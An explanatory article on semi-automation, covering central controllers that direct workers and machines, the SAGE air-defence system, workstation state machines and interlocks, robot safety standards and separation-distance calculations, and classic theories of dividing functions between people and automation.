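# Semi-automation: central computers that direct people and machines together

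## What semi-automation is and where it came from

In semi-automation, people carry out some steps of a process and machines carry out the others, normally with a central computer giving instructions to both. The term is most common in manufacturing, where it covers everything between fully manual and fully automated work.

For example, a worker might assemble pumps at a bench where a screen shows an instruction to fit the gasket and lower the cover. When a sensor detects the cover, a computer switches on a powered screwdriver. The worker drives four screws, the computer records how tight each one is, and the next instruction appears only if all four are within limits. The computer here is the central controller, meaning the computer or software that issues steps to people and machines. The worker is an operator, a person who carries out steps or runs a machine. The screwdriver and the sensor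 are the machines. Engineers use the word orchestration for the controller's work of assigning each step to a person or machine, putting the steps in order, and checking the results.

Similar arrangements exist well beyond the assembly bench. In factories, computer controllers prompt workers and run the tools and robots beside them. In many warehouses, software sends robots carrying shelves of goods to people who pick out the items. Ambulance services use dispatch software to match emergency calls with crews and vehicles. Robotaxis steer themselves with no driver on board and get advice from remote staff when their software can't handle a situation on the road. In a few shops, an AI program is the manager and hired people do the physical work.

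Instructions can run in either direction between computer and person. At the pump bench the computer instructs the worker. In other systems a person supervises the machine by setting its goals, watching it and stepping in when necessary. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea of "supervisory control" to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on remote robots that could reach some goals by themselves while a person chose the goals along the way. In many systems instructions run both ways. A warehouse picker follows the screen while a manager watches the same software and overrides it, and in an early air defence network people and a computer directed each other within a single minute.

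### SAGE

The US Air Force used the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network, to track aircraft over North America and guide fighters toward intruders from 1958 into the 1980s. IBM, which built the SAGE computers, described the system that SAGE replaced in a 1959 manual, *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central*, as completely dependent on human operation and too slow for the aircraft and missiles that appeared after the Second World War.

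People disagreed about how many attacking bombers the older system would stop. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official history from the Air Defense Command, reports claims from late 1950 that the radar network then under construction would stop no more than 5 to 30 per cent. In 1951 Project Charles, a study that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for the armed services, proposed using a high-speed digital computer for air defense. MIT already had such a machine, Whirlwind, and founded Lincoln Laboratory to build a trial system on Cape Cod.

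A rival plan, the British Comprehensive Display System, used electronics to give more information to the officers who directed the fighters, and left the rest to them. Project Charles rejected it, arguing that it could serve only one radar or a close group of radars. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who led the Air Defense Command, still preferred an American version from the University of Michigan, which was to pass data electronically between sites, because he wanted something ready by 1955 and thought the highly automated system was too far in the future. The objection to the British system largely explains why SAGE had a central computer. SAGE had to merge reports from many radars into one picture of a wide area, and people with telephones could not do that fast enough.

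Money was the other obstacle. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence that could stop 25 per cent of attackers was already highly capable, and that spending large sums to improve it would take money from the bomber force. According to McMullen, opposition within the Eisenhower administration seems to have ended that August, when the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device.

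*The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, the nonprofit company that split off from MIT in 1958 to continue the engineering, puts SAGE's cost above that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. At full deployment in 1963 the system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres, and 3 combat centres that oversaw them. Each direction centre covered one region, called a sector. *Sage*, a paper that three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, presented at a computer conference in 1957, describes a building with more than a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles connected directly to the computer. The computer contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. A second, identical computer stood by, because without a working computer the sector had no air defence.

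*SAGE System*, Hemphill's February 1959 article in the magazine *Canadian Aviation*, followed a single aircraft through such a centre. A long-range radar picked it up, and equipment at the radar site turned the signal into a digital message and sent it down a telephone line. The computer converted the range and bearing into positions on the sector's map and established a track as more reports came in. It then sent the radar site a request for the aircraft's height. This request already gave a person work to do, because after the height-finding antenna swung round, an operator at the site had to make the fine adjustments and press a button to send the reading back.

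The track now appeared on the screens of the Identification Room under the label "Pending". Staff had entered flight plans into the computer on punched cards, and console operators could display the track's height, speed and heading alongside those of a flight plan that seemed to fit. If they found no match within one minute, the identification officer had to label the track "Unknown" by setting switches and pointing a light gun, a hand-held photoelectric cell, at the track on the screen.

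An unknown track went to the Weapons Room, where a senior director assigned it to a weapons director. The weapons director called up a display showing which squadrons had aircraft available and where and when each could meet the intruder. He or she chose a squadron, ordered it into the air and handed the operation to an intercept director, whose console sounded an alarm. The computer calculated the fighters' heading and sent it directly to the aircrew by data link, or the intercept director read it to them. The weapons director still chose the tactics, and the computer adjusted the course to suit them. After the interception, the intercept director switched the fighters' assignment to "Return to Base" and the computer calculated their course home.

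Both people and the computer gave orders throughout. Officers entered which track was unknown, which squadron should go and what tactics it should use. The computer directed the radar operator to a patch of sky and gave the pilot a heading. It could also reject an operator's action, and Everett and colleagues mention a small display that could show why. Staff could modify the program's automatic features through switch actions, according to a manual by the SAGE Programming Agency (1970), the Air Force unit that maintained the software.

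Everett and colleagues list three kinds of work that stayed with people. Operators relayed the computer's output by telephone or radio to bases and weapons that had no digital link, a stopgap that a data link could replace. They recognised certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than the computers of 1957 could. They also made the tactical judgements, "such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment", which Everett and colleagues call the most important reason for having operators. The engineers give little argument for leaving these judgements to people beyond the view that people make them better. Another reason, which they do not give, is that nobody can reverse the mistake if a fighter shoots down an airliner.

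Identification was also less of a human decision than that list suggests. IBM explains that aircraft with the right radio equipment identified themselves automatically, and that the computer continuously matched flight plans against radar returns. The identification officer had one minute to deal with any aircraft left over, and a rule determined how to classify it if no match was found. Committing weapons left more room for judgement, because the computer displayed the options and the weapons director picked one.

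All of these accounts describe how SAGE was supposed to work, but no bomber raid ever tested it. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time the system was fully operational in 1963.

### Why firms stop short of full automation

The builders of SAGE kept people in the system partly because their computers could not do certain things. Firms today keep people for that reason and for some purely economic ones. Abbink and colleagues argue that full automation works where engineers can predict the surroundings with high accuracy and the consequences of a failure are acceptable, as on a conveyor belt. In more complex and less predictable places, people have to keep some control. These conditions for full automation have not changed much since the 1950s, though better machines allow more tasks to meet them.

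Making moulds for large metal castings is an example of work so complex that it is hard to automate. Workers fill a box with resin-bonded sand and compact it by hand, relying on experience that nobody has fully written down. *Model-based operator guidance in interactive, semi-automated production processes* (Langer, 2014) explains that an automatic process normally needs fixed procedures and quantities that sensors can measure, and the moulder's skill provides neither. In Langer's experimental cell, the machine therefore does the filling and compacting, while the operator marks on a screen where the sand needs compacting and receives measurements as the work goes on. This also keeps the operator away from the noxious fumes. Skilled people from the industry tried the cell in a first evaluation, which showed that dividing the work this way is feasible, but not that it is cost-effective.

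Production volume matters because a machine that does only one job has to earn back its cost on that job. *Human Hybrid Robot*, a paper on aids for assembly workers, notes that complex or small products are still assembled manually or semi-automatically when a firm makes single items, small runs, or large runs with many variants. *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* (Schmidbauer, 2022), a thesis on robots that work next to people, adds that the most economical division of tasks changes with batch size.

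People are also flexible. They can switch to a new product without a new machine, and they can cope with a part that arrives bent. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, adds that workers can spot a wide range of faults in quality control and decide on the spot what to do when something unexpected happens. But Langer points out that the quality of handmade moulds varies with the worker and is hard to reproduce, and that Germany's supply of skilled workers is shrinking. A foundry that keeps the job entirely manual may eventually find nobody to do it, which is a reason to automate part of the job even where the handmade product is excellent.

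### Authority, responsibility and shared control

A firm that decides to keep both people and machines must then decide which functions each will perform. Engineers call this second decision function allocation, and they often grade the result on a scale of "levels of automation".

Authority is the right, built into a system or its rules, to make a decision that takes effect. The weapons director in SAGE had the authority to choose a squadron. The designers gave the program a narrower authority to reject what an operator entered.

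Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, and the person who has it does not always have authority over the decision. Suppose the SAGE computer sent a wrong heading straight to a fighter by data link while an intercept director monitored the console. The director had not calculated the heading and might have had only seconds to notice the error, yet an inquiry could well have started with the director. Many designers hold that nobody should be responsible for a decision without the authority to make it, or have authority without the ability to use it well. This is hard to arrange in a system with a fast computer and a busy operator.

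Shared control, a narrower idea than semi-automation, means that a person and a machine both influence the same action, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel. Abbink and colleagues use the term only when the two act at the same time on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. If they take turns, this is usually called traded control. Most of SAGE was not shared control by this definition, because the officers and the computer each completed their own step and passed on the result.

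Other researchers define shared control more broadly. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and describe it as combining the actions of a person and an intelligent robot toward a common goal. Their survey of 195 recent robotics papers on shared control and "shared autonomy" includes 12 that used traded control and 14 that used supervisory control. Only 9 of the papers dealt with industrial robots, while 49 dealt with robots that assist people in daily life. Research on shared control therefore covers a person and a robot moving one arm or one wheelchair together in much more depth than a computer giving separate jobs to a hundred people and machines.

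## How a controller steps people and machines through a job

Like the computer at the pump bench, a central controller normally moves a job forward one step at a time. It gives an instruction, waits for confirmation, checks the result against limits, releases the next step and stores a record. The cycle is the same for people and machines, but they confirm steps differently. A robot sends a digital message when its program ends, while a person presses a button, scans a label or uses a tool that reports its own readings.

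Engineers call the part of the system that the worker interacts with a worker-guidance or assistance system. Hinrichsen, Riediger and Unrau (2016) define an assistance system as a technical system that takes in information from its surroundings to support people in their tasks. The worker gets information by sight, hearing or touch and sends feedback through an input device. The controller needs this feedback as its signal to release the next step.

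Programmers often write the cycle as a finite state machine, a list of the states a job can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table shows a simple one for a single station. Other software has already chosen who gets the task.

| State | What the controller does | Normal exit | Exit if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Shows the worker a step or sends a machine a command | Acknowledgement arrives: go to Wait | No acknowledgement: send again once, then Hold |
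| Wait | Runs a timer | "Done" arrives: go to Check | "Fail" arrives or time runs out: go to Hold |
| Check | Compares measurements with limits | Within limits: go to Record | Outside limits: go to Rework |
| Rework | Shows how to correct the fault and counts attempts | Go back to Wait | Third failed attempt: go to Hold |
| Record | Stores the result and unlocks the next step | Go to Instruct, or finish | Storage fails: go to Hold |
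| Hold | Keeps later steps locked and calls a supervisor | Supervisor clears the fault: go to Instruct | Supervisor scraps the part |

An interlock is a device or rule that blocks a step until a stated condition is met. The rule that keeps the next step locked until the check succeeds is a software interlock, while a switch that cuts a robot's power when somebody opens the gate is a hardware interlock.

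Time-outs work better for machines than for people, because a robot that takes three times as long as usual has probably failed, while a worker who does so may be fine. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) points out that operators talk to each other, take breaks and swap places, and that a robot system cannot foresee this. A controller should therefore remind the worker first and go to Hold only after a longer delay.

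### Bolting on a cover and releasing a robot

Suppose a worker has to attach a cover to a gearbox using four bolts before a robot lifts the gearbox onto a pallet. The worker scans a barcode, and the controller loads the steps for that model. A screen shows where the cover goes. When the cover is in place, a sensor in the fixture changes from 0 to 1. The controller receives only this digit, and an upside-down cover might also produce it, so a careful designer adds another sensor at a spot that only a correctly placed cover reaches.

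The controller now unlocks the power tool, and the screen shows the first bolt. The tool measures torque (twisting force) and the angle through which the bolt turns. Suppose the limits are 22 to 26 newton metres, reached after two to three full turns. The first two bolts reach 24.1 and 23.8 newton metres after about two and a half turns, both within limits. The next bolt reaches 24 newton metres after only half a turn. The torque is right but the bolt has hardly gone in, probably because it entered the hole crooked and jammed. The controller goes to Rework, and the screen shows an instruction to take the bolt out, inspect the thread and try again. This time the bolt goes in properly, and so does the last one.

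The angle limit also catches a worker who tightens the same bolt twice, because a tight bolt reaches full torque almost at once. To catch a worker who tightens the bolts in the wrong order, the tool would have to report its position as well.

The screen then tells the worker to step back and press a release button outside the robot's reach. The controller starts the robot only after it receives both the button press and an "area clear" signal from a separate safety system with its own sensors. It sends the lifting command, receives "executing" and later "done", and stores the serial number with all five tightening results, including the failed one. If somebody walks in while the robot is moving, the safety system stops the robot without waiting for the controller. The "done" signal then doesn't arrive in time, and the job goes to Hold.

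### Sending commands and receiving reports

In the early 1980s the US National Bureau of Standards built an experimental machine shop on these principles. *A Control System for an Automated Manufacturing Research Facility* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1984) describes its hierarchy of computers, which first ran together in November 1983. A cell controller took orders, scheduled the work and sent commands to workstation controllers, each of which ran a few pieces of equipment.

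At one of these workstations, a person loaded the trays. When the cell controller sent a command to replenish materials, the workstation controller looked up the order in a database, checked that the stock was available and displayed the required tray layout at an inventory terminal. The operator placed metal blanks in the sectors shown, and a robot cart carried the tray along guide wires to the machines. The workstation reported "executing", "done" or "fail" to the cell controller.

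The cell controller received these words without any detail about who or what had done the work. Albus and colleagues planned eventually to replace the operator with an automatic storage system that would return its own status reports. Because every step was reduced to a command and a status, the levels above would need little change, but the controller could not tell from "done" how well the operator had loaded the tray.

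If something blocked the cart's path, the workstation controller prompted a human attendant to intervene. It reported a failure to the cell only if intervention was impossible.

Confirmations between computers could also go wrong. The computers left messages for each other in shared areas of memory called mailboxes. A computer that read its mailbox too slowly could miss a message, and one that read too quickly could read the same message twice. To prevent this, the sender numbered each message and the receiver sent the number back. The same problem affects any controller that repeats a command after a time-out. If a cart doesn't reply to an order for a tray, it may never have received the order, or it may have delivered the tray and its reply got lost. If the order is numbered, the cart's computer can recognise the repeat and does not fetch a second tray.

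A later workstation in the same facility followed the one-step-at-a-time rule strictly. *The Vertical Machining Workstation Systems* (Jun, 1988) explains how the workstation's software broke a job into a list of one to hundreds of tasks, sent one task to the equipment, and waited for a status report before sending the next. A program called the Equipment Command Verifier first checked whether each task was safe to carry out. Software flags and physical locks prevented the workstation and the delivery system from using the same tray at once. An operator at the console could take control even while the cell was directing the workstation.

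The verifier relied on stored data about each blank's position in the tray, orientation and size, which the workstation got from the database when the tray arrived. So if somebody had put a blank in the wrong place, a command could have passed the safety check and still sent the robot's gripper into solid metal.

### Leaving the decision to the worker

Langer's foundry cell came out of joint research with Dirk Söffker on guiding workers in semi-automated production. In this cell, the operator approves and corrects the machine's steps. A robot moves a 3D sensor over the mould box, and the software calculates how much sand each part of the box needs and plans a path for the sand mixer. The operator can change the path by moving markers on a touch panel, then presses "play" and confirms. The robot adds a layer of sand, and the sensor scans the box again. The operator then marks or approves the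 places to compact, the software sets the energy of the blows, and the robot compacts the sand with an impact tool.

Sensors in the tool measure force and movement, and the software uses these measurements to calculate how firm the sand has become. The design uses traffic-light colours to show which areas are too loose, correct or too firm. If some areas are too loose, the operator decides whether the robot should strike them again. The tool can't loosen sand that is too firm, so the operator has to accept the area or abandon the mould. Compaction usually has to finish within about 15 minutes, because later blows break resin bonds that do not form again. The design locks optional actions until the current task is complete or the operator has resolved an error.

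Six workers from two casting companies tried the cell. The filling paths they drew in an exercise away from the machine differed widely. On the real cell, five of them mostly accepted the path the software proposed, perhaps because they thought it was good or because accepting it was easier than changing it. Some disliked the loss of control, particularly because they could not change the order in which the robot compacted the sand. The moving machinery sometimes distracted them, and they accidentally made wrong inputs.

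Langer did not measure in this trial whether the moulds were evenly firm, and the real cell did not yet have the colour display, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the workers made better moulds that way.

### False confirmations, failed sensors and bypassed interlocks

A controller acts on signals, which can be wrong even when every program works as designed. In the simplest case, a worker presses "done" for a step that is not done, perhaps by mistake. An experienced worker who does three steps in one movement and then presses the button three times may one day leave out the middle step, and the controller will still record all three as complete.

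Asking for more button presses may make this worse, because people get used to pressing without looking. It is usually better to confirm the step by measuring the work itself, as with the torque tool. A scale under a box of bolts can also detect that someone has taken four. But each measurement covers only part of the step, and the scale can't detect whether the bolts were installed or dropped on the floor.

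Sensors fail too. Cutkosky, Fussell and Milligan (1983), in *Precision Flexible Machining Cells within a Manufacturing System*, designed a cell around simple devices such as microswitches because these were reliable and easy to connect. They accepted that this seriously limited the errors the cell could detect, and they expected that a person might have to watch for broken cutting tools at first. A microswitch can also stick at "part present", and the controller will then start work on an empty fixture. One defence is to have the controller accept a new part only if the switch has read "empty" since the robot removed the last one. Engineers wire gates and emergency stops so that a broken wire stops the machine, just as an open gate would.

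A bypassed interlock is harder to detect because someone has faked the normal signal. Suppose a robot stops whenever a worker opens the gate to clear a jam. If this happens many times a shift, the worker may tape a magnet over the gate switch so that the controller receives "gate closed" all day. A switch that responds only to its own coded tag is harder to bypass, but fixing the cause of the jams is better because it removes the worker's reason to bypass the switch.

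Under the current robot safety standard, ISO 10218:2025, designers are expected to consider such behaviour. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the standard with its 2011 edition and find that it now covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Misuse is fairly easy to foresee at a gate that workers must open dozens of times a day.

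### Why safety functions are separate from scheduling

At the gearbox station, the central controller decides when the job needs the robot to move, and a separate safety system decides whether the robot may move while people are nearby. The safety system has its own sensors and means of stopping the robot, but it cannot start a job. The robot moves only when both systems permit it, and either can stop it.

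Scheduling software is large and changes whenever the factory introduces a new product, so nobody can retest every combination of events each time. A function that stops the robot when somebody crosses a line is small enough to test thoroughly and seldom needs to change. Keeping the two separate also protects people from the false confirmations described above. The safety system will still stop the robot even if the central controller has the wrong data about a tray or has crashed halfway through a command.

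In the Bureau of Standards' research factory, a "watchdog" computer monitored the robot's joint positions and stopped the robot if it moved too fast, accelerated too hard or was about to enter a forbidden space. But according to Albus and colleagues, the watchdog used the "hold" input of the manufacturer's robot controller, so the stop depended on that controller working. In Langer's experimental cell, a loop that monitored the emergency stop ran in the same application as the loop that handled the touch panel, so a production cell could not rely on such a loop alone.

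Safety sensors also have to meet stricter requirements than sensors that track progress. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, a paper on cameras and location tags, explains that the way a device works often rules it out as a safety component. A camera that counts parts well enough may therefore be unsuitable for protecting the person who loads them.

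*Towards safety4.0* describes three layers of machine-safety standards: general design principles, rules for one aspect of safety across many machines, and rules for one kind of machine. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, is in the middle layer, and ISO 10218 is specific to industrial robots. In Europe, manufacturers use these standards to help show that a machine meets the law, which from January 2027 will be the EU Machinery Regulation.

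The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets out the separation in more detail than before. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock, which prevents a stopped machine from restarting without a deliberate reset, and monitored standstill, in which the safety system checks that a stopped robot stays still. Safety settings need checksums, which reveal altered data, and protection against unauthorised changes. Most robots need safety functions at "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, but small, slow and weak robots can meet a lower level. The standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because even a gentle robot arm can be dangerous when it holds a sharp tool.

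According to ISO (2025), the part of the standard on complete robot cells excludes places open to the public and the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform. It is therefore not enough to establish that robotaxis or robots that drive around a warehouse are safe.

### How far away a person has to be

When no fence separates a person from a robot, the safety system can slow or stop the robot as the person approaches. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. It depends on the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines as the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together, whose content is now part of ISO 10218:2025. Himmelsbach and colleagues give it as:

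S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h is how far the person travels while the robot system reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

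In one example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop the robot.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | Given | 0.15 m |
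| Intrusion and uncertainty margins | Given | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.09 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. When the system does not measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). That is a brisk walking pace, and somebody running at 3 metres per second would need a distance of 1.65 metres, so the usual figure does not protect everybody in every situation.

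Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time also adds 0.26 metres to the distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. If the stop signal had to pass through a busy scheduling computer that added half a second, the distance would grow from 1.09 to 2.39 metres. This is another good reason to give the safety system its own direct connection to the robot.

The safety system can also use the formula in reverse and calculate the highest safe speed at the current distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes this approach. For a robot that brakes steadily, the result is:

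v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − M)) − aT − v_h

In this equation, v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is the reaction time, S is the current distance and M is the sum of the margins. The robot in the example decelerates at about 3.3 metres per second squared. It can move at 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.09 metres away and at about 0.65 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away. It must be stationary at 0.36 metres.

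Many cells use a simpler rule. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner to monitor an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear and stops when somebody enters the protective field. When somebody is only in the warning field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they get closer. With the numbers above, a straight line from 1.09 down to 0.36 metres would allow 0.60 metres per second at 0.8 metres, so the simpler rule makes the robot only slightly slower.

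A light curtain is even simpler, stopping the robot as soon as anything crosses its beams. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this as the usual industrial method. But a robot can keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away if its control system continuously measures the person's position and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could reach.

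Cautious assumptions cause many unnecessary robot stops. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the assumption that people move at constant speed. They tested two methods that also use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during an emergency stop. The better one adjusted the robot's speed and kept it closer to its planned path, with 63 per cent less average error than the other.

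Himmelsbach and colleagues address a different cause of lost time. Ordinary safety sensors treat a driverless cart like a person, so the robot slows down for every delivery. They propose using thermal cameras to tell carts from people and letting carts come closer. In their measurements, the cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away, but clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal. Because mistaking a well-covered worker for a cart could injure somebody, a system of this kind would need to treat every doubtful object as a person, even though this wastes a few seconds when the object is a cart.

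## Dividing functions and authority between people and computers

At the gearbox station, the worker places the cover and drives the bolts, while the computer checks the torque and unlocks the next step. An engineer chose that division before anybody worked there. Since the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have looked for general rules to guide this choice.

### Fitts's list

The best-known early rules for dividing work between people and machines come from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised a US government board on research for a future system. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. One chapter compares people with the machines of the time.

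| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
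| Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Experiments supported some of these entries. In one, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls; an autopilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

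Taken literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better, but Fitts and colleagues added two cautions. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that comparing abilities leaves out some drawbacks. For example, many control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and assistants could no longer see what the air traffic controller beside them was doing. The assistants learned less on the job, and the aviation authority faced the prospect of opening special training schools.

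They also thought that people were poor at watching automatic equipment for long periods, and recommended that machines monitor people instead. Equipment could, for instance, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way. People kept the trains moving, and mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. Interlocks on modern assembly lines apply the same principle.

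Several entries in the table are now out of date, because software recognises patterns very well and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts came to think little of the list, and in 1962 he described a paradox in the approach. Anyone who understands exactly how a person performs a function has most of what is needed to build a machine that performs it. The left-hand column therefore largely listed abilities that nobody could yet describe precisely, so it was bound to shrink.

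### Ten levels of automation

In Fitts's list, each function belongs to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers work shared by the two. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance, here an underwater vehicle with a mechanical arm. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do the work alone.

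An experimental arm at MIT in the same period divided control between an operator and a computer. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and recorded a short series of commands. The computer then made the arm grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the sequence. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

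Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer:

| Level | Division of the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer at most carries out the decision |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
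| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and its program determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer's program also determines whether to do the job at all |

The most important step for a busy operator is from level 5 to level 6, where actions no longer need approval and go ahead unless somebody objects. An operator who doesn't respond because he or she is on the telephone has then in effect agreed.

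The scale also mixes two things, since levels 1 to 6 mostly concern who may decide, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. A single number doesn't describe well a computer that acts alone and explains everything, or one that asks for approval and explains very little, though a designer could reasonably want either. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

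### Four stages, applied to ambulance dispatch

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Suppose an ambulance service uses a computer to match emergency calls with crews. Its designers might divide the work like this:

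| Stage | Computer's part | People's part | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Collects vehicle positions and the caller's location | A call-taker asks about the patient | Fairly high |
| Analyse it | Estimates travel times and ranks calls by urgency | A dispatcher corrects obvious errors | High |
| Decide | Proposes a crew | The dispatcher approves or picks another | Medium (level 5) |
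| Act | Sends the address to the crew's screen | The crew drives there and treats the patient | Low |

Separating the stages allows the service to consider changing one without changing the others. For example, it might let the computer send a crew to a suspected cardiac arrest immediately but still require the dispatcher's approval for everything else. A designer would learn very little from a description of this service as "60 per cent automated".

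Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging each such change mainly by its effects on people. They ask whether it alters the operator's workload or awareness of the situation, makes the operator too trusting, or causes skills to fade. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. In the ambulance service, a poor choice of crew for a sprained ankle delays care by a few minutes, but sending a district's last free ambulance to that patient could lead to someone else's death. The same decision stage may therefore need different levels of automation for different calls.

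The stages also depend on each other. If a vehicle's reported position is ten minutes old, the estimated travel time will be wrong, and so will the proposal. The dispatcher's approval gives little protection, because the dispatcher's map shows the same outdated position.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was concerned more with the work that automation leaves to people than with how much to automate. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators oversee continuous production from a control room. In her account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible. This leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

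Operators have to take over when the automatic control fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. But manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Taking over is also harder than routine control because something has usually gone wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling.

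People are also left to check the computer. If a firm installed it because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than people, operators cannot verify those decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, even without the loss of attention that comes with long monitoring.

She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators at a very reliable plant get almost no practice, while those at a plant with frequent alarms get plenty. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that is too risky. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present, apparently because they also saw a need for practice.

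Bainbridge also discusses computers that give people instructions, as is usual in semi-automation. She argues that if the operator only passes the computer's instruction on to a machine, the computer could activate a more reliable device directly. People following advice react more slowly than people carrying out their own plan, and they get no practice in thinking about the process. It is therefore odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when no instruction applies.

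This objection is weaker at an assembly bench than in a control room. The pump worker is there partly because a person can fit a gasket more cheaply than a machine can, so there is no "more reliable device" to replace them. But the objection applies fully when a gasket arrives bent and the screen has no instruction for it.

Much of Bainbridge's paper is argument, but she reviews some experiments on when computer help is useful. Ephrath and Young found that people controlling a single variable did better by hand, while people in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot. In another study by Ephrath, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Help therefore seems most useful when the workload is high. But Sinaiko observed that people let a computer assign most of the work when things were quiet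 and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

Chu and Rouse tried adjusting the division automatically. Their computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the operator was in manual control, or when three were waiting and an autopilot was on. This avoids a fixed level of automation, but Bainbridge warns that the person must always know which tasks the computer has taken. Otherwise both can end up doing the same task, or neither does it, as in a badly organised human team.

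### Does automation replace human work or change it?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the view, still present in Bainbridge, that automation moves some tasks from people to machines and leaves the others behind. They argue that Fitts-style lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (the MABA-MABA of the title) cannot work, because automation changes human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. In their view, designers should worry less about who does what and more about how people and automation can get along.

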